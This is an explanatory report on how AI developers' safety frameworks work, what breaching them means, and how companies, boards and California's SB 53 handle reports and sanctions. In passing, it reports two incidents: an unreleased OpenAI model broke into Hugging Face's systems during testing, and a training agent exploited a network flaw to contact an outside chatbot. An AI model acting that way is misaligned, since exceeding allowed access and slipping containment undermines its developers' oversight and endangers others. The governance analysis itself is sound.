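# What happens when an AI developer breaches its own safety framework

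## What is a safety framework, and what counts as breaching one?

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will test its most capable models for dangerous abilities, what protections it will add if it finds them, and who in the company makes the decisions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has the Preparedness Framework; and Google DeepMind has the Frontier Safety Framework. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, most frameworks focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that act with a high degree of autonomy.

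Developers began publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. Much of the content is still backed only by the developer's promise, although SB 53, a 2025 California law, now requires the largest developers to comply with their frameworks. A developer breaches its framework when it fails to do something that the version in force at the time commits it to do. Company documents usually call this noncompliance.

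### What a framework contains

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve companies' frameworks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, found nine recurring elements, which fall roughly into four groups: capability thresholds, tests, safeguards and internal governance.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which the developer must have stronger safeguards. Anthropic (2024) set its thresholds in advance in version 2.0 of its policy. Under that policy, a model reaching a threshold means that the risk under existing safeguards has risen and the company must move to a higher standard. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree make and use a weapon of mass destruction. OpenAI has two levels for each kind of risk it tracks, High and Critical. By METR's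 count, nine of the twelve companies set capability thresholds, while Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA do not.

Tests show whether a model has reached a threshold, and nine of the twelve companies state when or how often they will run them. Anthropic's 2024 version required a full assessment when a model had at least four times the "effective compute" (computing power, adjusted for better algorithms) of the last one assessed, or after six months of accumulated improvements. Testers also had to test versions of the model without its safety training, since refusals can hide an ability.

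Safeguards come in two main forms. All twelve companies describe limits on how people can use a deployed model, such as filters, monitoring and restricted access. Eleven describe security for the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model. Nine companies also name conditions under which they would stop deployment, and eight name conditions under which they would stop development.

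The governance part of a safety framework sets out who makes decisions. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. A release against the group's advice is therefore not in itself a breach, because leadership has the right to overrule the group.

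The if-then commitment ties these parts together. In its general form, which the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) lays out, a developer promises that if a model has a certain capability, then certain protections will be in place. Suppose a developer writes:

> If a model can guide a person with a biology degree through making a known pathogen, we will not release it until outside testers have spent two weeks trying and failing to get past its filters. We will publish the result.

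Real commitments are longer, but they work in the same way. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, that finding calls for safeguards during development as well as before release.

However, not every sentence in a framework is a commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it declines to follow unilaterally. Anthropic also keeps a "roadmap" of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments". Missing one of these goals does not breach the framework, but failing to report the miss does, because Anthropic commits to reporting whether it met its goals.

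### From company policies to the Seoul commitments

Anthropic published the first of these policies on 19 September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* describes the policy's most notable feature as a commitment to pause the scaling of its models, or delay their release, whenever its safety procedures could not keep up. A week later, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) explained that under such a policy a developer specifies what level of capability it can handle safely with its current protections, and the conditions under which continuing would be too dangerous. METR had helped develop the concept but expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. OpenAI (2023) published its first Preparedness Framework on 18 December and called it a "living document".

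The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) turned the practice of a few companies into a shared pledge. Sixteen companies signed in May 2024, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, xAI and China's Zhipu.ai, and METR counts four more since. Each agreed to publish a framework by the next summit, which France held in February 2025. They agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable and to explain how they would stay within them. They also committed not to develop or deploy a model at all if no mitigation could keep the risk below the threshold.

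In the Seoul text's single paragraph on accountability, the companies promise to adhere to their commitments through internal governance arrangements that they keep under review, with assigned roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources. They also promise to report publicly on implementation, except where a report would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society. They will explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing whether they adhere to their frameworks. A company could satisfy that clause by explaining that no outsider does. The text contains no penalty and does not assign any government or other body to rule on whether a company has kept its commitments.

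(The word "breach" has a different sense in the Seoul text, where it refers to a model crossing a risk threshold. A developer can report such a crossing and respond to it exactly as promised, in which case it has breached nothing.)

Because of legal requirements, some developers now have more than one relevant document. In May 2026, OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices align with SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (OpenAI, 2026). Its Preparedness Framework remains in force and includes practices that go beyond legal requirements. Anthropic likewise uses separate documents for legal requirements that exceed or differ from its policy. Anyone who alleges a breach must therefore first identify which document the developer failed to follow, since the legal consequences may attach to only one of them.

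### Five cases

People use "breaking its safety framework" for several different things, and the invented pathogen commitment is enough to tell them apart.

The simplest kind of breach is a missed deadline or test. A developer might assume that its new model is too weak to help with pathogens, skip the test and release it. Even if the model turns out to be harmless, the developer has failed to do what it promised. Outsiders can often spot missed deadlines. Anthropic, for example, commits to publishing a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, so anyone could notice a gap of eight months. The Seoul pledge also set a deadline for having a framework, and METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, still showed six signatories without one in late 2025. Those six missed the pledge's deadline but did not breach a framework of their own, since they had none.

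Releasing a model without a required safeguard is usually more serious. Suppose a developer tests a model, learns that it can help make a pathogen, and releases it with unfinished filters because a competitor has just launched. Such a release would break OpenAI's rule that it does not deploy a model at the High threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. But a missing safeguard is a breach only if the framework required it at the time. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing, and that OpenAI's new monitoring was not running on it. OpenAI later made that monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs. Its absence was a serious failure of judgment, and OpenAI's chief scientist admitted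 that the company had underestimated the model, but the requirement did not yet exist.

A developer may also falsely state that it complied with its framework. For example, it might announce that outside testers spent two weeks on the filters when they had six days. The statement is false even if the filters are excellent. This case differs from the others because customers, investors and officials may rely on the statement. A statement can also become inaccurate when practices change. When Anthropic describes its safeguards in a risk report, it commits either to keep its practices in line with the description or to track and report noteworthy departures. It can therefore change its practices, but failing to report a noteworthy change may break that commitment.

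Many accusations of a breach will depend on how the framework is worded. Suppose a developer hires a contractor that earns most of its income from the developer, and counts the contractor's staff as "outside testers". If the framework doesn't define the term, critics and the developer can each cite it in their favour. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, collected real examples of loose language: Anthropic wrote that it "may also solicit" outside expert input before final decisions, and OpenAI called its original risk thresholds "speculative". They warn that a reviewer faced with such terms may have to report that compliance is impossible to determine. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of twelve frameworks, similarly found that vague commitments make it hard to establish whether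 a company has kept them. Developers can reasonably defend some of this vagueness. Anthropic found that fixed lists of controls for future models were too rigid, and it now prefers to specify what a good argument for safety must show. That may well produce better safety decisions, but it also gives critics fewer specific commitments to cite when they allege a breach.

In the last case, the developer changes the rule before it would bind. Three days into the two weeks of testing, it publishes a new version of its framework that requires only three days, and releases the model. On the definition used above, it has breached nothing, since it followed the framework in force. A developer may make such a change in good faith. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new safety level by the time it developed models at the level below, saying that dangerous capabilities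 do not arrive in neat levels. The Seoul text allows companies to change their approaches as long as they publish the changes and their reasons. A developer can still breach its framework by failing to follow the procedure for changing it. At Anthropic, the board must approve a new version, and the company must publish it by the day it takes effect, with a record of the differences.

### From a breach to a sanction

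A sanction is a penalty imposed on the developer, or on someone who works there, because of a breach. Someone must first detect the failure, and someone with authority must decide that it was a breach, before anyone imposes the penalty.

The staff who run the tests and build the safeguards are best placed to detect a breach. Internal reviewers may also find one, as may the outside firm that Anthropic commissions about once a year to check its procedural compliance. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that will examine the company's models and safeguards from within: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Journalists, independent researchers and regulators are further removed. All these outsiders depend on what the developer lets them see. Homewood and colleagues point out that the same is true of a company's own senior managers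 and board, who may know much less than the people carrying out the framework. They also describe a reason for a company not to look too hard for breaches. If a review shows that the company knew of a potential harm and did not respond properly, a court may later treat this as evidence of negligence.

More people can notice a possible breach than have the authority to decide whether one occurred. A journalist or a hired reviewer can conclude that a developer broke its framework, but that conclusion binds nobody. Inside the company, the decision may fall to an executive, a safety officer or the board. At Anthropic, one official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, approves releases, interprets the policy and receives reports of noncompliance. Staff can report to another executive instead, and a complaint about the officer must reach at least one board member. Outside the company, a regulator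 or a court can decide, but only where a law covers the framework or what the developer has said about it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, found that even the fuller frameworks of the leading developers sometimes lack "clear decision authority".

Even an official finding of breach may have no consequences for the company. Homewood and colleagues set out three ways for a company to respond when a review finds noncompliance: delay nothing (the "minimalist" option), delay certain actions until it complies in key areas, or delay them until it complies in all areas.

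When a breach has consequences, each takes one of four forms. Internal consequences are those the company imposes on itself or its staff, such as an investigation, a postponed release or a dismissal. Reputational consequences come from people who trust the developer less and act on it, such as customers who buy elsewhere or researchers who resign. Regulatory consequences come from a public authority with power to demand documents, order changes or levy a fine. Judicial consequences come from a court, after a government, customer or shareholder sues, and may be an order to stop or an award of money. Companies and the public can impose the first two kinds without any law, but regulators and courts can act only if the breach also broke a legal rule.

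## What do developers' own policies say happens after a breach?

Anthropic has committed to investigate any reported breach of its safety framework, correct any breach it confirms and inform its board. OpenAI promises to investigate safety incidents and to write a repair plan if it falls short of the EU's Code of Practice. None of these commitments penalizes the company, for example with a fine or a fixed period in which it may not release models.

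### A report's route through Anthropic

Suppose Anthropic had made the pathogen commitment invented earlier, and one of its engineers learned that the outside testers had spent six days on the filters instead of two weeks. Anthropic has a separate policy for reporting this, which it first published in December 2025. Employees and board members can use it, and apparently so can research partners and organisations that test the models. The policy covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), a commentary by AIWI, a group that campaigns for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, notes that Anthropic handles other misconduct under policies it had not published at the time.

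The engineer may sign the report or submit it anonymously through NAVEX, an outside reporting tool. Anthropic lists two other channels for safety concerns, an emergency system for harmful uses of its services and a general forum for suggesting improvements. An engineer who isn't sure whether six days counts as a breach can ask informally before reporting. Anthropic added this option in an update released to staff in February 2026, according to its public policy history (Anthropic, 2026).

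At Anthropic, an engineer's report of a possible breach goes by default to the Responsible Scaling Officer, a post that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, held in December 2025. The engineer can instead send it to an executive who does not report to the officer.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers what happens next in a single paragraph. Anthropic must investigate promptly and keep a record of the report and its findings. If Anthropic confirms the report, it must take "appropriate and proportional corrective action". That could mean giving the testers their missing eight days, delaying the release, or disciplining the manager who cut the test short. The policy doesn't specifically require any of these, and Anthropic decides what is proportional.

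Anthropic's board receives a quarterly update on all reports of potential noncompliance, including those the company could not substantiate. This is useful because managers cannot keep a complaint from the board simply by rejecting it. The board gets prompt notice only of confirmed reports that involve "a material safety risk". If Anthropic decided that the filters were excellent despite the shortened test, it could wait until the next quarterly update to tell the board about the test.

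Anthropic makes a weaker commitment to tell the public. Even for a confirmed, serious breach, it says only that it "may" give public notice. It would disclose some breaches in its regular risk reports, but a test that ended early might not count as a departure noteworthy enough to include. The outside firm that reviews Anthropic's compliance could also find the missing eight days, but Anthropic does not commit to publishing the firm's conclusions.

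The officer also approves releases, so a report about one of the most serious breaches, releasing a model without a required safeguard, would probably concern the officer's own conduct. In the December 2025 version of the reporting policy, such a report went to Anthropic's president. The July 2026 Responsible Scaling Policy sends it to a board member but does not require that director to be independent of management, so the director could also be an executive. The policy has no similar provision for a report about the chief executive, who shares the final decision on risk assessments and releases with the officer.

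### What correction has meant in practice

The best public example of Anthropic correcting its own breaches dates from October 2024, before the current procedure. After the first year of its policy, Anthropic reviewed its compliance and published four shortfalls:

- It finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced some of the tasks in its tests of autonomy without updating the policy, which on one reading it had to do.
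- Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason in steps or taking the best of several attempts.
- In one area, it had not designed its tests to establish the safety margin that the policy called for.

Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk, and nobody appears to have been penalized. It began systematically tracking the gaps in its testing techniques and concluded that it needed a better process for monitoring compliance. It also revised the policy to extend the testing interval from three months to six, resolve the ambiguity about the autonomy tasks, and note that current methods could not give a confident estimate of the safety margin.

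This record supports two readings. Anthropic looked for its own failures and published them, including a lapse of only three days that an outsider would have struggled to discover. An automatic penalty might have made it less willing to look. But the company also decided alone how much the failures mattered, and its response to three of the four included changing the text it had failed to follow. The changes may well have been sensible (Anthropic said that the longer interval would prevent rushed, lower-quality testing), but they show that "corrective action" can require little of a developer.

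The four lapses were also minor. There is no comparable public account of how Anthropic handled a confirmed breach that carried a material safety risk. Outsiders also have little information about how often staff use the reporting channel. AIWI wants companies to publish the number of reports they receive, how many are anonymous, and how often the people who made them suffer retaliation. No leading AI company had published these figures by December 2025, although Anthropic had informally given METR some information about use of its channel.

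### OpenAI's incident procedures

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a procedure for safety incidents. OpenAI may learn of a possible incident from an employee who escalates a concern, or from automated monitoring, users, regulators or the press. Staff then follow an internal document, the AI Safety Incident Response Plan, to decide whether the event qualifies as an incident, how severe it is and which teams to notify. Response teams investigate the cause and contain the damage. Afterwards OpenAI works on longer-term fixes, may write a retrospective, and reports to the authorities if the law requires it.

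The six-day test does not clearly fall under this procedure, because no model has escaped and no user has come to harm. OpenAI gives the plan a broad scope, so staff might still treat the shortened test as an incident, but the framework does not specify whether a missed commitment counts as one. OpenAI's compliance staff may be more likely to deal with it, since the company promises ongoing legal and compliance reviews to make sure that its risk management follows the framework. It also promises to assess the framework itself at least every twelve months.

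OpenAI's framework says that if the company finds it has not adhered to the EU Code, it will "draft and implement a remediation plan". This is the clearest consequence the framework states for a breach, and there is no equivalent for SB 53. OpenAI also commits to showing material changes in the framework to the Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. The framework does not similarly commit OpenAI to telling the committee about individual breaches.

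In November 2026, OpenAI added more detail in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to a Japanese news report on the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before public release. Each review covers the safeguards as well as the model. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may halt training or hold back the release.

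The same document contains a broader promise to investigate than the one in the governance framework. OpenAI will investigate any safeguard failure, even if it caused no harm, and will disclose it outside the company where possible and appropriate. Under OpenAI's disclosure policy, any employee can propose an incident for publication, which Anthropic's policy does not provide for. If staff disagree about whether to publish, however, the decision goes to the Safety Advisory Group, which consists of OpenAI's own leaders.

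It is less clear how much these disclosure rules cover beyond model behaviour. OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* in September 2026, along with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models. The framework would cover a model that got around a restriction, but it was not designed for cases where a manager waives a required test.

### Pauses after a failure

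OpenAI has twice stopped important work after its safeguards failed. The first pause followed the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company was pausing frontier training and moving resources to safety. 日本時事新聞 reported that OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on its latest model intended for release, and put its largest planned training run on hold.

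The second pause began on 20 September. During a training task that involved searching for information, an AI agent found a flaw in the network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring caught this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking it three minutes later, but the company took about two and a half hours to stop the job. It then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated the cause and added two independent layers of blocking.

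These pauses are evidence that a developer will sometimes accept a setback for its own failures. Nearly two weeks without training its strongest models is a substantial sacrifice for a company with close competitors. But OpenAI took both pauses in response to what its models had done, and it decided for itself when it had done enough to resume. A developer that skips a test and has no visible accident faces much less pressure to pause.

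OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argued for a stricter rule, under which the company would need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It described full safety cases, meaning evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough, as an "aspirational north star", and said OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify the practice. If OpenAI made this rule binding, a run without the documentation would have to stop, and no one would need to decide on a punishment.

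A rule of that kind has no effect once a developer has released a model in breach of its framework, unless the framework also requires the developer to withdraw the model or delay the next one. Anthropic's policy does not require a pause after a confirmed breach. Its earlier commitment to pause, which Williams and Freund mention in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, applied when protections were not ready, and the current policy keeps a narrower version. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In other circumstances, it is free to pause and says it would "strongly consider" doing so.

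### How the stated consequences compare

| | Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | OpenAI: Frontier Governance Framework and November 2026 procedures |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting channel | Named or anonymous report to the Responsible Scaling Officer or another executive; at least one board member receives a report about the officer | Employees escalate possible safety incidents and can propose incidents for publication |
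| Investigator | The company, usually through the Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal response teams |
| Board notice | Quarterly for all reports; prompt if confirmed and a material safety risk | Safety and Security Committee oversees decisions and sees material framework changes; no specific commitment to notify it of each breach |
| Public disclosure | Optional for a confirmed, serious breach; risk reports cover noteworthy departures from described safeguards | Safeguard failures, where disclosure is possible and appropriate |
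| Required correction | "Appropriate and proportional" action | Remediation plan for breaches of the EU Code; longer-term fixes after incidents |
| Required pause | None tied to a breach | No release while risk exceeds the acceptable level; no pause tied to a breach as such |
| Sanction on the company | None | None |

Other developers have published less about how staff can report a problem. OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024. But in December 2025, AIWI found that Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and xAI (now part of SpaceX) had published only fragments of theirs or nothing at all. A company may have a good internal channel that it keeps private, so this finding is more about transparency than the quality of the procedures. But if staff at one of those four companies reported a breach, outsiders could not check whether the company had followed its own rules in response.

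Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI also signed the Seoul commitments, which don't specify what a company should do after a failure. Most of the frameworks that METR compared include conditions for stopping deployment, usually when a model is too dangerous for the available safeguards. They don't specify the company's obligations to anyone if it notices the danger and continues anyway.

### Can a company punish itself?

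One objection to all these procedures is that a company cannot credibly punish itself. If it fined itself, for example, it would keep the money. Executives who released a model early to beat a competitor are unlikely to withdraw it, and they may supervise the people investigating them.

The objection holds for fines, but a company is made up of people with different powers and interests. A board can dismiss a chief executive, and a committee with the authority to block a release can penalize a breach without imposing a fine. So it matters a great deal whether people outside management learn about a breach and what they can do about it.

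Anthropic's directors receive the quarterly updates and must approve any change to the policy, but they have less control over individual releases. Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on the releases that depend on it. The board receives the decision afterwards, together with the report and internal feedback.

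One exception applies when Anthropic argues that a risky model is acceptable because competitors' models already create much of the same risk. If that argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the risk report, so each has a veto. The policy does not specify who decides whether the argument has played a major role.

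The members of the Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in Anthropic, and the Trust has the right to appoint a majority of Anthropic's directors. Version 3.2 of the policy, in April 2026, also allowed the Trust to request an outside review of a risk report and required it to approve the reviewers. The reviewing organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its reviewers see the report with almost nothing removed. In a public review, they can criticise the report and Anthropic's conduct during the review, as long as they protect confidential information.

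These powers are useful after a breach, but only indirectly. If the trustees suspected a cover-up of the six-day test in a risk report, they could ask for a review and approve reviewers likely to be candid. But if the reviewers confirmed the suspicion, the policy would not let the trustees order a pause or discipline anyone. They might not even hear about the engineer's complaint, because under the policy, noncompliance updates go to the board, while the Trust's regular briefings concern risk reports, including training, tests and safeguards. The Trust's strongest response would be to use its power over the board's membership, but that is slow and drastic for anything short of a serious breach.

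At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee has more formal authority than the Safety Advisory Group, which only advises. Delaware's attorney general allowed OpenAI's restructuring to proceed in October 2025 on terms that let the committee require safeguards, up to halting a release, even where the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release. The committee could therefore respond to a breach by stopping the next model's release, but it does not have to, and it can act only on breaches it learns about.

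In October 2026, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed appealed to this committee, and also to the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that these bodies are responsible for overseeing safety and that the dismissals were making colleagues afraid to speak. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors and to set clear rules for working with outside organisations. They also said that "internal policies were being developed in real time" during the investigation of the Hugging Face incident.

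The letter gives only the researchers' side, and they deny acting outside their job mandates. Still, the case shows that OpenAI can impose a severe sanction quickly when it believes an employee has broken its rules. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has set out comparable sanctions for a breach by the company itself.

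## Who can discover or report a breach, and are they protected?

In California, an employee who reports a breach of a safety framework to the authorities or to a manager now has legal protection against retaliation. Contractors and outside assessors have much less protection. Anthropic and OpenAI have recently let assessors work inside their companies, but none of the announced arrangements requires an assessor to tell a regulator about a breach.

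### Why outsiders miss most breaches

Anyone can check whether a developer has kept some commitments, such as publishing its framework or releasing a risk report with a new model. But most of what a framework governs happens inside the company, where outsiders can't see which tests the staff ran, who could copy the model's weights, or what evidence the leadership had when it approved a release. The public knows that Anthropic once finished some tests three days late only because Anthropic disclosed it.

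A breach that causes no harm is even harder to detect. Suppose a developer's framework requires a test of whether a new model can help someone make a pathogen, and a manager cancels the test to meet a launch date. The model turns out to be no use to an attacker, so there is no accident to investigate, and the company's report on the model describes only the tests it ran. An engineer on the testing team notices the missing test and knows that the company broke its own rule, but sees no immediate danger to anyone.

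Whether anyone else ever learns of the skipped test depends largely on what the engineer expects to happen after reporting it.

### What a company's own promise is worth

Most insiders start by telling someone at work. AIWI cites figures from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, on whistleblowers in other industries. In 75% of the SEC's successful cases in 2021, the insider had reported internally first. In the retaliation cases that the SEC documented, 95% of the people had done so. These figures describe different groups, so they don't show how much riskier an internal report is. An employer is also unlikely to retaliate over a report it doesn't know about. Still, the figures explain why the National Whistleblower Center, a US nonprofit, urges insiders to be cautious about company channels.

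Anthropic's reporting policy addresses this fear by stating that the company considers internal reports of noncompliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy legally protected from retaliation. It also commits Anthropic to checking its own compliance through monitoring and internal and external reviews. The engineer's report fits the reporting policy well because the engineer only needs to suspect noncompliance and doesn't have to show any danger.

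When Anthropic published the policy in December 2025, AIWI could not tell which law the company had in mind when it called such reports legally protected. If the protection came only from the policy, an engineer who lost their job would have to rely on the company's own promise, which would be difficult to enforce. SB 53 has supplied at least part of the missing legal basis since January 2026.

### Two kinds of protection under California law

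California already had a general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code. It protects any employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the employer broke the law and reports it to a government agency, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. Before SB 53, it did little to protect an employee who reported a skipped safety test, because skipping one was usually legal.

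SB 53 changed this in two ways. First, it made it unlawful for a large frontier developer to disregard its own published framework. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, concludes that any employee can therefore report such a failure under the general law. The same applies if the company makes a materially false statement about its compliance.

Second, SB 53 gave a smaller group the right to report dangers even when no law has been broken. Section 1107.1, as reproduced by the legal publisher FindLaw, protects a "covered employee" who has reasonable cause to believe that the developer's work puts the public in "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk.

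Both terms in that provision are narrow. A covered employee is someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk and theft of a model's weights that leads to injury or loss. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*, they also include loss of control of a model that causes injury or death, and a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls where this materially raises catastrophic risk. LawAI notes that "covered employee" could include anyone who works on information security or only a small safety team, and expects that a court may have to decide.

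Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a developer's model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

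The engineer who learned of the skipped test saw no danger, so would have trouble using this second protection. The first protection requires only reasonable cause to believe that the company failed to comply with its framework, and the cancellation of a required test is good evidence of that. SB 53 therefore protects a report of a harmless breach of the framework more clearly than a report of a serious danger that the framework doesn't mention.

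The engineer's protection depends on two conditions. First, the framework that the company published under SB 53 must require the test. If only a separate voluntary policy requires it, skipping it may not be unlawful, although an engineer who reasonably confused the two documents might still be protected. Second, the engineer must report to a recipient the law covers, such as California's Attorney General or a manager. SB 53 also covers reports to a "federal authority", but LawAI warns that this term may not include members of Congress. LawAI also warns that the law does not explicitly protect telling the public, even when danger is imminent.

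### The anonymous channel and the remedies

SB 53 also requires large frontier developers to run an internal channel for covered employees to report anonymously. The company must give the employee monthly updates on its investigation. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those a report accuses. The law now requires something similar to Anthropic's promise to give its board quarterly updates on noncompliance.

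LawAI found that an employee needs only "good faith" to use the anonymous channel, but needs "reasonable cause to believe" to be protected against retaliation. Someone with an honest but poorly founded suspicion could therefore use the channel properly, be identified, and have no claim under the section if the company punished them. Being identified is a realistic worry because only a few people may know about a particular test, and the law does not explicitly forbid a company from trying to find out who made the report.

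If the company dismissed the engineer, the law would make the engineer's case easier to win than an ordinary employment dispute. The engineer would have to show that the report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company would then have to prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed the engineer anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. Meanwhile, the engineer could ask a court for a temporary order against the retaliation. The court must consider whether the dismissal would discourage other covered employees from reporting, and the order, if granted, would stay in force during an appeal.

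An employee who wins a lawsuit can recover attorney's fees, but it is less certain whether they can also win damages. LawAI expects that they could, while Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises the lack of compensatory and punitive damages and predicts litigation over what relief is available. Section 1107.1 preserves remedies under other state laws, so a court may have to settle the question. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 per violation for retaliation, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53. A $10,000 fine is trivial for a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a lawsuit from the employee is probably the stronger deterrent.

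### The dispute over the September amendments

SB 53 as enacted protects fewer people than its earlier drafts did. One draft protected employees and contractors who reported risks or noncompliance, according to a California Legislature analysis. Early drafts also covered board members and corporate officers, according to an investigation by the San Francisco Public Press, a nonprofit news outlet. Between 2 and 5 September 2025, amendments replaced this wording with the narrow definition of a covered employee. A State Assembly committee analysis noted that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions, because recent amendments had gone into print late the week before.

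The narrower definition disappointed several early supporters. The Signals Network, which supports technology whistleblowers, called it "concerning". Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a transparency group, argued that an employee would need "a crystal ball" to show that a risk would cause enough damage to qualify. In June 2025, the governor's expert panel had recommended protection for all employees, contractors and third parties.

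A covered employee can report a foreseeable catastrophic risk before anyone is hurt, and needs reasonable cause rather than proof. The Public Press reported that the law protects only reports about four types of critical safety incident, three of which require that someone has already suffered harm. This part of the criticism goes too far, because the statute uses those incidents to define who counts as a covered employee, not what that employee can report. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, told the Public Press that he thought the law protected reports made before or after harm, and the text supports that reading.

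Supporters also defended the narrowing itself. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, said that if too many people had whistleblower protection, more of them might use it unfairly against companies. Gandhi said the aim was to protect the public while taking seriously companies' concerns about trade secrets and being "dragged in public". This concern is reasonable for disclosures to the press, but it is a weaker argument for excluding contractors, because the law only protects disclosures to public authorities and people inside the company.

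Wiener called the protection for reporting dangerous but legal practices a bold new step. The Public Press found that federal laws for aviation, cars and railways had long protected such reports, including those by contractors. The change did extend California's general whistleblower law, which had previously covered only reports of violations. Out of Control's *More on SB 53* argues that California already gave whistleblowers significant protection and that the new provisions have "serious side-effects".

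The amendments weakened protection for reporting framework breaches less than the dispute suggests, because every employee can still report one under the general law. Contractors lost far more, because neither SB 53 nor the general law protects them. AI companies often hire contractors to attack their models in search of weaknesses or to run safety evaluations, and a contractor who ran the pathogen tests would be as likely as any employee to notice that one was missing. LawAI thinks that a contractor who works full time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court to treat them as an employee.

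Ganz and Koch object more broadly, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, that the law leaves employees with a greater moral responsibility to report risks than the legal responsibility it places on their companies. They think the state could still improve matters by how it interprets the law. In 2027, the Attorney General will begin publishing anonymised annual reports based on whistleblower disclosures, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). These reports should provide the first public evidence of how much staff use these rights.

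### Protection in Europe and the proposed US federal law

The EU's Whistleblower Directive, adopted in 2019, requires member states to protect people who report breaches of many kinds of EU law. The AI Act extends the Directive to infringements of the Act itself from August 2026. The Directive protects a much wider group than California law, including contractors, job applicants and former staff. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation. LawAI considers the lack of protection for family members a weakness of California's SB 53, because in the San Francisco area both spouses often work in AI.

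Under the Directive, the person reporting must have reasonable grounds to believe the information is true. They can go to a public authority without first telling the employer. They can also go public in some circumstances, such as when the authorities fail to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent. If the employer then harms them, it must prove it did so for another reason.

The engineer's difficulty is whether the skipped test counts as an infringement. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so skipping a test of whether a model can help someone work with pathogens could break that duty, but missing a purely voluntary commitment would not. An engineer employed in San Francisco would probably also struggle to use protections that depend on the national laws of EU countries, even if the company sells the model in Europe.

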